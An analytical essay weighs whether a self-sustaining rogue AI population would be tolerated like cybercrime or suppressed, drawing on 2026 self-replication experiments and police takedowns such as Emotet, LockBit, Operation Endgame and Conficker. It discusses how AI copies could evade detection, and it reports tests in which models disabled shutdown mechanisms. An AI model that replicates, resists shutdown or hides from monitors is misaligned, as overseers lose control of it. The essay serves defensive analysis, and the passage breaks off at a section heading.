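# Whether a visible rogue AI population would be tolerated like criminals or suppressed

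## The question and the comparison with cybercrime

A rogue AI population is a set of AI copies that no person or organisation controls and that can keep itself running and add new copies. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, together with the software that lets it act, for instance by running programs or sending payments. Newspapers in 2026 used "rogue AI" more broadly. The definition here excludes an agent that breaks its instructions while its developer can still stop it, and one that escapes a test but stops for good when someone reboots the server it reached.

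Police and security firms know of many cybercriminal operations that keep running for years. This gives some reason to doubt that the discovery of a rogue AI population would lead to a quick, concerted shutdown, as one might expect. The population might keep running as those operations do, or it might meet a response that no criminal group has ever faced.

### Known and located

A population is known when defenders (police, intelligence agencies, security firms, the companies that run networks and servers) are aware that it exists. A copy is located when they know which machine it runs on. Odd traffic or a string of similar break-ins can reveal a population without revealing where any copy runs, and defenders have to locate a copy before they can unplug its machine.

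*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which this gap decided the outcome. The players, who included AI researchers and former officials, faced an AI that went rogue in plain view. They took a few months to shut it down internationally, going as far as unplugging the servers. By then copies were hidden on a few other computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. The exercise is weak evidence about the real world, because a game like this mostly reflects what its players already believe about a superintelligent opponent. But it does show how everyone can know that a population exists while nobody can locate its last copies.

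The size of the gap would depend on where the copies' reasoning is computed. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI, and listed twelve kinds of trace that an AI outside human control might leave. They judge the most reliable at present to be traffic to the small number of cloud companies that run the strongest models. An agent that depends on such a company sends every step of its reasoning through a chokepoint, a service that the population needs and the provider can withdraw. A copy that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public, so that anyone can run it and no company can withdraw it) on its own machine sends nothing there. Bollinger and colleagues find that outsiders can see less as a system moves from the cloud to local hardware. The populations that are easiest to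 find are therefore also the easiest to switch off, so a population that lasted would probably run open-weight models on its own machines.

### A scale of responses

"Tolerated" and "suppressed" are too coarse on their own, because much police work against online crime falls between them. Five levels of response cover the range.

| Response | What defenders do | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
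| Ignored | They know it exists and spend nothing on it | It grows or shrinks at its own pace |
| Monitored | They collect information and leave the copies running | The same, though they locate more copies |
| Disrupted | They strike from time to time | It drops, then recovers |
| Suppressed | They keep up action that removes copies faster than new ones appear | It shrinks |
| Eradicated | They have removed the last copy | No copy is left |

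Tolerance covers the first three rows. An operation is tolerated if it survives because defenders who know about it do not, or cannot, commit the resources needed to end it. This does not imply approval. A botnet, for example, is a network of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Defenders can monitor it with a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the traffic infected machines send towards their controller. They can disrupt it with a takedown, an operation that seizes or disables the servers, domains or accounts it depends on. If the botnet is back at full size six months later, defenders have tolerated it in this sense.

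Whether shutdowns suppress a rogue AI population or only disrupt it depends on how quickly copies are added and removed. If a population of *N* copies has a monthly growth rate *g* (the share added) and a monthly removal rate *r* (the share shut down), it will have *N*(1 + *g* − *r*) copies a month later. It shrinks only while *r* is greater than *g*. A single large takedown can push *r* very high for one month without changing the trend. If a population doubled every ten days, defenders would have to shut down half of all running copies every ten days just to hold it level.

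Eradication is even harder, because a single undiscovered copy can be enough to restart the population. If the copies run an open-weight model, then even after all of them are removed, anyone can still download the weights, which are the main thing needed to make new ones.

### The comparison as an argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for expecting tolerance runs as follows.

1. The authorities know of many criminal operations online, and some of these survive for years.
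2. They survive by earning money online, by running on rented or hijacked machines, and by hiding where the machines and their operators are.
3. A rogue AI population could do the same things.
4. So being known need not be fatal to a rogue AI population.

There is little dispute that societies tolerate some cybercrime. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) puts the global damage from cybercrime in the trillions of dollars a year and still calls it "largely manageable", a description that roughly fits tolerance.

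So far, the AI side of the comparison is only a hypothetical scenario. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, imagines an AI system that finds a cloud provider and moves onto hardware its developer does not control, either paying for the service or running without the knowledge of whoever pays. From there it could hack more machines or obtain money such as Bitcoin. No one has shown an AI supporting itself this way for months, but human criminals routinely do each of these things.

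The second premise is the weak point because it may be true but omit what matters. Criminal groups might survive mainly because of conditions an AI would not share, such as a government that tolerates them or damage too small to provoke an all-out effort to stop them. If so, the comparison fails even for an AI that hides and earns money as well as any criminal group. Three such differences deserve attention.

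A rogue AI population has no people to arrest, which at first sight favours the AI. Arrests remove skilled people from a criminal group and deter others from joining, but neither effect applies to software. Defenders therefore lose one of their main tools and must go after machines, accounts and money instead.

A rogue AI population also has no state with an obvious reason to protect it. Some criminal groups operate from a safe haven, a country whose authorities protect them or do not act against them. An AI population that obeys nobody has less to offer a government than a gang that avoids the targets the government wants left alone, and it could become a threat to its host, which makes suppression more likely.

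Priority is another difference, and perhaps a larger one. Police have to divide their time between a gang that extorts money from companies and every other gang. A set of AI copies multiplying outside anyone's control could become the top priority, with intelligence agencies and armed forces involved as well as the police. Some of what protects criminals today could be overcome with enough money and effort, and a sufficiently frightened government might commit both.

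On this first count, suppression seems more likely than toleration, but this is uncertain. Money and political will are not enough on their own to find a hidden copy, and a state might shelter an AI it believed it could use.

### How real the subject is at the end of 2026

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (its parameters) out of where they are stored, installing the model on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. They tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though the models could do many of the parts and were improving fast. Three pieces of work from 2026 then combined several of those parts.

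In May, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, placed an AI agent on one machine and a server with a planted security flaw next to it, then told the agent to break in and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered queries. Across more than 1,000 experiments the results varied widely by model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, reached 81%, where a version nine months older had managed 6%. (The Claude models were installing an open-weight model, since they have no access to their own weights.)

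The same team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one instruction to an agent on the first. Without human help, the model copied itself from the first machine to the second, then from the second to the third and from the third to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the team then ended the experiment. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compared this speed with the median of ten days that a company takes to notice an intruder.

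The June study came closer to a population in the sense defined above. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used an open-weight model to plan its attacks. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, it took control of about 23 machines and installed itself on about 20 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest lines of descent reached a seventh generation. The worm ran entirely on stolen computing power, with copies on machines that had a suitable chip doing the reasoning for copies on simple devices without one.

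That study also suggests that patching would slow an AI worm, but that no single patch would stop it. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited was enough to interrupt them. The AI worm worked out an attack for each machine, and it used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

In Anthropic's October study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a population would need expensive hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a simplified test of the whole sequence, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, spread a small one to all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters and under can do many of the steps but make mistakes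 when they have to do them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, a few weeks from now, if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect a population on such devices to grow slowly, doubling over days, and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

AI copies running on a botnet would have many places to hide but little computing power. The Anthropic researchers linked 15 off-brand television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, slower than most people type. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press, relays their estimate for Kimwolf, a real botnet made up largely of such boxes and cheap routers. Kimwolf had more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15,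 these could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, with the combined power of about 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips that data centres use by the thousand.

### What the tests leave open

All of these settings favored the attacker. In the Palisade test, each server had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder could reach them. The agent also already knew each server's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding exposed, breakable servers with the right chips, which they did not test. Guan and colleagues seeded every machine on their network with known weaknesses and deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment, so their results are weak evidence of how long a stealthier version would go unnoticed. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, points out that the Anthropic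 researchers left a maintenance port open without a password and treat their figures as an upper bound.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts raise a further objection to the Palisade result. They argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. Small models on household devices avoid this problem because hardly anyone monitors a television box's traffic, but they are less capable. When Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and listed three devices it was allowed to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. A version four times the size would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. For now, a copy capable enough to spread by itself needs hardware that is fairly scarce and often monitored.

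The largest gap in the evidence for the comparison with cybercrime is whether copies would persist. The experiments measured how copies spread over hours, or at most a week, when nobody was trying to remove them. This gives some idea of how fast they might multiply unopposed, but not of how fast they would be removed. The copies also didn't have to bring in money to cover their running costs, as criminal operations must every month.

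The agents were also following instructions to spread. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts matters for how likely a rogue population is, but less for what happens once one exists. A person could release one deliberately and then lose control of it.

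Nobody has confirmed a self-sustaining AI population in the wild. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not check their methods against real cases of AI outside human control because none had been confirmed. The summer's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, did not change that. In October, Sourbut wrote that AI had already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape was hypothetical. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

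A rogue AI population could exist unseen, because locally run copies show outsiders little sign of their activity. The October results make such a population unlikely on cheap devices for now, since the models that fit on them still fail at the full sequence. The results are less reassuring about larger open-weight models on hijacked servers. Those models can complete the sequence at least against poorly defended targets, and the main protection may be that few suitable servers are open to attack.

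## Why criminal operations known to the authorities keep running

Police have spent years trying to remove criminal operations from the internet, and their record is probably the closest evidence of how fast defenders could remove a rogue AI population. For an operation to end, a victim has to report it, and police have to take the case, find out who is behind it, obtain legal authority and often another country's help, and seize machines or arrest people. The criminals then have to fail to rebuild. Most cases fail before police seize anything, and many operations that lose their machines come back.

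### From a complaint to an arrest

Most victims never go to the police. *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US think tank Third Way, used an estimate that one victim in six reports the crime. Underreporting hides large operations less than small ones, because if a gang attacks hundreds of companies, police will hear of it even when most of the victims keep quiet.

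Cases are next lost when police decide what to work on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) says its complaint centre now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, up from roughly 800 in 2016. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists separate recording systems for complaints, investigations and prosecutions, so it is hard to tell what share of complaints nobody pursues, but staffing gives an indirect indication. IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026) reports a law firm's count of 448 fraud and computer misuse offences in England and Wales for each full-time member of the police teams that handle them. Offences rose 88% in five years and staff 31%, so the number of offences per staff member grew by more than 40%. Staff with that many cases will investigate few of them properly.

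Of the stages at which police lose cases, identifying a suspect is the best documented. The *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime* for 2025, the yearly survey by Germany's federal criminal police (BKA), reports that German police recorded 333,922 cybercrime offences and cleared about 13% of them. They cleared 31.4% of the 126,034 offences in which the offender acted from inside Germany, but only 2.0% of the other 207,888, in which the offender was abroad or, far more often, in an unknown location. An offence counts as cleared once police know the legal identity of at least one suspect, even if they have arrested no one.

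Part of the gap between 31% and 2% comes from how police sort the cases. If they cannot work out where an offender was, they count the case as foreign, so the foreign category includes cases that were hopeless from the start. Borders also contribute to the gap. The BKA notes that legal obstacles and uncooperative foreign authorities can block an identification even when investigators have promising leads. The 2% figure does not show how many cases fail for lack of evidence and how many for lack of foreign help. Bavaria's clearance rate is also low for crime of all kinds committed from abroad, three quarters of it over the internet. The Bavarian Interior Ministry (2026) reports that police cleared 4.8% of 108,976 such offences in 2025, down from 5.8% the year before.

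Arrests are rarer still. For 2016, Eoyang and colleagues estimated at most 927 arrests for computer crime, compared with 298,728 complaints to the FBI, a rate of 0.31%. Allowing for unreported crime, the rate was perhaps 0.05%. In the same year, American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes. The estimate is rough because they had to guess the FBI's own arrests from earlier years, and because many of the complaints were not about break-ins. But counting only the roughly 193,700 more serious complaints still gives a rate under 0.5%.

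All of these are rates per offence, so they are weaker evidence of how long an operation survives than they seem. A single gang can be behind thousands of complaints, and one arrest can end all of its activity. A rogue AI population would also be one very large case, so the fate of the most prominent criminal operations, the ones police chose to pursue, is a better guide than the fate of the average complaint.

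### Why police sometimes watch

Police sometimes choose not to disrupt a criminal operation they know about. One reason is to identify its users. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how police shut down AlphaBay, an illegal online market, and its users moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring Hansa's server. A decade before the Hansa operation, the FBI had run the servers of another criminal market, DarkMarket, from its offices in Pittsburgh.

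Police may also wait so they can act against many targets at once, because when they close a single illegal service, its customers tend to move to a competitor. Before a large action in December 2022 against booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it fails), researchers working with the police checked every active service weekly, tested it and ranked it by size. Police made test purchases to establish that the services were breaking the law before seizing the 48 largest they could reach.

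Police can gain more from what they learn by waiting than from an early seizure. After they shut down SmokeLoader, a botnet whose operator charged other criminals to install their malware, they found his customers' names in a seized database and later arrested several of them, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

An operation keeps doing harm while the authorities watch it, and how much depends on how fast it grows. A market for stolen goods is about the same size after another month of surveillance, but a rogue AI population that doubled every ten days would be eight times as large. Defenders could therefore easily lose more by waiting than they gained from locating a few more copies.

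### Three operations that came back

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other gangs access to the computers they had infected. On 27 January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers and redirected the infected computers to machines under police control. In April, German police used that connection to remove the malware from the computers, which most takedowns don't do. Emotet still returned that November, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers they already controlled.

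Emotet came back much smaller. The US Justice Department had counted about 1.6 million infected computers in the months before the takedown, and security researchers at Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 in March 2022. The takedown stopped Emotet for ten months and left it much smaller when it returned, which is a good result by the standards of this field. Emotet was able to return because people who knew how to run it were still free and had business partners willing to help.

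Police concluded that attacking criminal infrastructure was worth repeating. According to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*, the BKA first did this against Emotet and has done it several times a year since 2023, while also prosecuting suspects, naming them publicly and confiscating money.

The LockBit case shows that naming criminals can add to the effect of seizing their servers. LockBit is ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. Its developers supply it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. In February 2024, in Operation Cronos, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) seized the group's servers and took over its website. The group had a new site up within a week. But the police had also taken its internal records, and in May they named the Russian they believed to be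 its leader. By the NCA's count, the number of active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 and monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73%. Affiliates have to trust their supplier, and the police had shown that LockBit could not keep their details secret.

LockBit nevertheless survived. Its developers released a fourth version, then a fifth in September 2025. The Austrian Interior Ministry (2026) writes that the group still dominates the ransomware scene. The BKA's figures suggest a more modest position, with LockBit the fourth most common of about 100 ransomware variants in cases reported to German police in 2025. Two years of pressure seem to have reduced LockBit from market leader to one of several large competitors.

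That did not reduce ransomware attacks. German victims reported 1,041 in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. Police action had stopped two other groups, 8Base and BlackSuit, and a third, BlackBasta, broke up over internal quarrels, but the BKA found that two more groups, Akira and SafePay, mostly took their place. Among the customers of Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, the share who paid fell from 49% in 2021 to 24% in 2025. But the total that ransomware groups received worldwide hardly changed from 2024 to 2025, because the average payment rose.

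Lumma Stealer recovered fastest relative to the scale of the takedown. It is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other login data from infected computers, and its developer rents it to other criminals. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before 21 May 2025. That day, with a US court order and help from several police forces, it seized or blocked about 2,300 of the domains (web addresses) that Lumma relied on. By July, the security firm Trend Micro saw activity close to its earlier level. An anonymous campaign that autumn to publish the names and personal details of Lumma's alleged operators hurt it more, at least for a time, and customers moved to other infostealers, including StealC.

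In all three cases, defenders destroyed much of the operation's infrastructure, and people who were still free replaced it. Emotet stayed down the longest, in a case where police had cleaned the infected computers as well as seizing the servers.

### Operation Endgame

The largest continuing effort of this kind is Operation Endgame, in which European and North American police attack the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first way into a network. Fortune (2024) reported four arrests in the operation's first action, in May 2024. Police have carried out four more actions since.

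| Action | Servers taken down | Some of the malware hit | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Bumblebee, SmokeLoader, IcedID | Police hit Bumblebee again in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Over 300 | Bumblebee, DanaBot, Qakbot | DanaBot was back by November 2025 |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Not among the main targets of the two later actions |
| June 2026 | 326 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | Police hit StealC again in November 2026 |
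| November 2026 | 235 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | Too early to say |

The second action was partly a response to the limits of the first. Its targets were new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the 2024 takedowns, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists Bumblebee among the strains hit, a year after its first shutdown. Police also obtained arrest warrants for 20 people (Eurojust, *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*, 2025), but a warrant has little effect while the suspect stays in a country that will not act on it.

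By the third Operation Endgame action, observers expected some recovery. heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* calls the targets "temporarily disabled", and TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* notes that DanaBot had already resurfaced.

The pace was quicker in 2026. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that police took down 326 servers and 142 domains in one week in June. Palmer's *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (2026) adds that they removed SocGholish, which spreads through fake browser updates, from about 15,000 infected websites. Police also publicly "neutralised" the infostealer StealC in June, but in November they seized 102 StealC servers, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026). StealC's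 operators may have rebuilt after June, or police may have missed these servers the first time.

Gootloader, another of November's targets, had been infecting computers since 2018. The US Justice Department puts the damage at about $28.8 million, with at least 25,000 infected computers and ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. Dutch police say in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that it evaded police for so long because its operators kept changing its complicated methods. So an operation of moderate size could last eight years even though police knew about it and, at least towards the end, were trying to stop it.

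These figures, such as the number of servers seized, measure police activity and are weak evidence of how much crime the operation has prevented. Measuring the effect on victims requires counting attacks before and after the operation and estimating how many would have happened without it. Researchers have done this most carefully for booters.

### How far attacks fall, and for how long

Booters suit this kind of study because their attacks leave traces that outsiders can count. Many of the attacks bounce traffic off badly configured machines, so researchers run decoy machines that look exploitable and record each attempt to use them. In 2019 Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, fitted a statistical model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form:

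ln(expected attacks in week *t*) = *a* + *bt* + seasonal terms + *cD*

In this equation, *a* sets the starting level and *b* the long-term growth. *D* is 1 during the weeks when a police action seems to have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so *c* measures the size of that effect. The FBI's action of December 2018 took 15 booter domains offline and came with three arrests. For that action *c* was −0.393, and since *e* to the power −0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% below the level the model predicts without the action. Vu and colleagues used the same type of model, with four datasets, to study the two waves of seizures that began in December 2022.

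| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the botnet Mirai and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
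| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | Vu and colleagues |

The true effects may be smaller than the table suggests. Collier and colleagues looked for dips in the data first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to find an event for every dip. They also found no consistent effect from court cases in general, so the two sentencing rows are somewhat doubtful. Attacks often fall around Christmas even without a takedown, so Vu and colleagues treat their 20–40% as an upper bound. But the drops differ between countries in ways consistent with a real effect. After the Webstresser arrests, for instance, attacks fell clearly in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in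 Russia, where users had less reason to fear extradition.

Attacks recovered from a 32% drop in ten weeks, much faster than market growth alone would explain. In the 2019 model, attacks rose by about 1% a week over the long run, and at that rate the recovery would have taken about 39 weeks. Most of it must have come from customers finding other services and operators reopening theirs.

Vu and colleagues directly observed services reopening after police seized them. Of the 48 services police seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of which they had already seized in the first wave, and all 11 returned. Between the two waves, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two, and the share of seized domains registered with companies in the United States fell from 88% to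 69%.

The seizures hurt the services they hit, and reopened sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than before. Of the 23 services that never returned, two openly gave up, and their operators offered domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance work. The rest quit quietly. Attack volumes recovered anyway, apparently through small new booters, while the two largest services, which accounted for more than half of all reported booter attacks, survived both waves of seizures. A takedown can therefore ruin a particular business without reducing the total amount of crime, and the total is what matters for a rogue AI population.

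The interval between strikes matters as much as their force. The two waves were about 20 weeks apart. If the first cut attacks by 30% for six weeks and the second did nothing, the average reduction over the interval was about 9%. To keep the market down, police would have had to strike every month or two, with each strike as effective as the first. They seized 27 more booters in December 2024, but by then the market had had a year and a half to recover, so these strikes count as disruption on the scale of responses set out earlier.

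Two cheaper measures worked surprisingly well. The longest drop in the table came after an FBI agent telephoned the owner of HackForums, who then closed the section where many booters advertised. The NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning young people in Britain that such attacks are illegal. Growth in attacks on British targets stopped for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

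### Three kinds of cause

Criminal operations survive discovery for three kinds of reasons. Some depend on the humans who run and use the operations, some on states, and some on the low priority police give the operations.

Criminal operations can recover from losing their servers because the people who run them know how to set up new ones and still have partners, savings and customers who want the service back. This explains why Emotet returned through TrickBot and why some booters reopened within a day. Gootloader also lasted partly because people kept changing its methods. But depending on people is also a weakness, because operators quit when they are frightened, partners fall out, and customers leave suppliers they no longer trust. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably stayed profitable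 even so, and it ended only when its two operators were arrested.

Police can seize servers and arrest suspects only where a government lets them. Some governments are slow to help, and a few, especially Russia's, provide a safe haven. This obstacle matters most in prominent cases. A dozen police forces pursued the ransomware group LockBit, seized its servers and named the man they believed to be its leader. He remained free because he was in Russia, and more police funding would not have changed that.

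Many criminal operations keep running because they are a low priority for police. A subscription to a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service) costs a few dollars a month and most attacks last minutes, so each one does too little harm to justify an international investigation. The same is true of most of the 3,000 complaints the FBI receives each day. Police therefore work through a queue and carry out takedowns every few months, which gives operators time to rebuild. Low priority also explains some of what looks like skilful hiding, because investigators can often find a well-hidden server if they have a year to spend on it. Priorities can change within days, as they did after criminals attacked the US fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline in 2021.

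The three kinds often work together, and the published figures do not separate them. A case in the German 2% may have failed because the offender hid well, because a foreign prosecutor did not answer, or because nobody had time to write to him. Still, the cases suggest that low priority explains why most small operations last. It explains much less about LockBit or Lumma, which lasted because police could not reach the people behind them and those people could rebuild.

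## What changes when there is nobody to arrest

LockBit and Lumma depended on a few people who could rebuild them. In a rogue AI population, every copy might know how to rebuild it, and there may be nobody for police to arrest. Whether that makes the population harder to end than a criminal group depends on how much arrests achieve against such groups, and on what defenders can do to software that they aren't allowed to do to people.

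### What an arrest does

An arrest can stop a lot of crime because skill is unevenly spread in a criminal group. One developer may maintain the malware that hundreds of affiliates use. An arrest also deters some would-be offenders and makes the remaining members wonder who has talked. The suspect may inform on partners in return for a shorter sentence, and the seized laptop may hold years of chat logs.

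| Effect of an arrest | Nearest equivalent against a rogue AI population |
|---|---|
| Removes a skilled person | Deleting a copy removes some computing power, but other copies of the same model have the same skills |
| Deters others | Works only if copies act to avoid shutdown and can avoid it by behaving differently |
| Yields informants | Defenders can run the same model themselves and study what it does |
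| Yields seized devices | A captured machine may hold the copy's memory, passwords and the addresses of other copies |
| Creates distrust | Defenders can impersonate copies or tamper with captured ones |

The first effect almost disappears. Copies differ in what they have stored, such as stolen passwords or money, but a new copy of the same model starts with the full set of skills.

Defenders might learn more about a rogue AI population than police usually learn from human informants, who know only part of the story and may lie about it. If the population runs an open-weight model, defenders can download that model, put it in thousands of simulated situations and count how often it takes each action. They could also rehearse an operation against it, which police have never been able to do with a duplicate of a gang leader. The results would be imperfect, because each rogue copy's behaviour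 also depends on its instructions and memory, and someone may have retrained it.

Like criminals, rogue AI copies would have some reason to distrust each other. They could sign their messages cryptographically, but a signature proves only that the sender holds the right key, and defenders who capture a machine may capture its key too. Copies that never communicate avoid this problem, but they can't warn or help each other.

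### Deterrence as a calculation

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model an offender compares the expected value of a crime with what he could get by using his time in some other way. The expected value is

*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the gain from the crime, *p* is the probability of punishment, *f* is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and *U* is a function that measures how much the offender values each outcome. For an offender who values every dollar equally, the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. If we ignore what he could earn honestly, the crime is worth committing whenever the gain is greater than the probability of punishment times its severity.

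The United States makes roughly one arrest per 2,000 computer crimes, so *p* is 0.0005 and a punishment would have to be 2,000 times as large as the gain to deter a single offence. A career criminal faces a much higher cumulative risk. If each offence carries the same independent risk, someone who commits 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of being arrested at some point (1 − 0.9995^1000). So arrests probably deter some people who run large operations, at least those who live where police can arrest them.

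The usual punishments in *f* do not carry over to software. A copy cannot go to prison, and a fine matters to it only as lost working capital. Defenders can threaten shutdown, which may have some deterrent effect. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a simple task. Their aversion to shutdown is practical, since a model that has been switched off cannot complete its task.

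But this kind of aversion gives defenders little to bargain with. If 10,000 copies are pursuing the same goal, losing one hardly hinders it, so *f* is close to zero for a single shutdown. Only the loss of most or all copies would be a severe punishment, and defenders can't credibly threaten that until they have located most of them.

The threat also has to depend on what the AI does. If defenders delete every copy they find, a copy that sells translations faces the same punishment as one that attacks hospitals, and under the model neither has a reason to hold back. In practice, defenders would look harder for the copies that did more damage, so *p* would rise with the harm. An AI capable of this calculation would then have a reason to stay small and quiet, but no reason to stop running. This deterrence would make tolerance more likely, because the authorities would have less reason to spend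 money removing a quiet population.

### What defenders gain

There is a case that having nobody to arrest helps defenders. Police seldom identify anyone behind a cybercrime from abroad, so arrest was never a realistic prospect for most of these offences, and defenders lose little without it. They also do not have to extradite a program or prove its guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Once they have located a copy and have authority over the machine, they can delete it that day.

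However, the arrests that did happen often hit the most important operations, such as the booter vDOS. Pressure can also make people quit without being arrested, as some booter owners did after the December 2022 seizures. A criminal group or an AI company has to keep its staff willing to work, while an AI copy on a hijacked server needs only power and a connection.

On balance, having nobody to arrest probably makes a large rogue AI population harder to end, though by less than it first appears. The closest human comparison is a gang whose members all live in a safe haven and could each rebuild the group alone. Defenders gain the freedom to delete copies, but this helps only to the extent that they can find the copies and obtain authority over the machines running them. Malware that its operators have lost or abandoned gives some idea of how this works out.

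### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 domain names from the date and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators needed to register only one of the names to regain control.

In February 2009 Microsoft, several security firms, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names announced a joint effort that became known as the Conficker Working Group. They calculated in advance which domain names the worm would try to contact, and registered or blocked them. They pointed many of the names at sinkholes, which are servers run by defenders, so that infected computers reported to them instead.

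The operators responded within weeks. A new version generated 50,000 names a day, spread over about 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de), and each infected computer tried 500 of them. If the group missed one name that the operators had registered, about 1% of the computers running that version would contact it that day. The group now needed daily help from registries worldwide, and mostly got it. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and in April 2009 the operators installed a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of the machines this way. They then seem to have given up on the botnet. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of whoever wrote Conficker, but as far as is publicly known, no court has convicted anyone of writing it.

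The Conficker worm long outlasted its operators' interest in it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied six years of data from the sinkholes and found nearly a million machines still infected. Several countries had set up centres to help owners clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how fast infections declined. Infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP, the old version of Windows that many of the infected machines ran.

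Estimates of Conficker's peak range from a few million computers to more than ten million. If the peak was five million, a fall to one million in six years is a decline of about 2% a month. That just qualifies as suppression by the definitions used here, and much of the decline came from people throwing away old computers.

The sinkholes received the internet address of each infected computer that went online, and the internet provider could usually match that address to a customer. The main difficulty was cleaning the machines, because nobody had both the authority to clean a stranger's computer and a strong reason to do it. The owners had little reason to clean their own, since a worm without an operator rarely caused them trouble.

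### The abandoned PlugX worm

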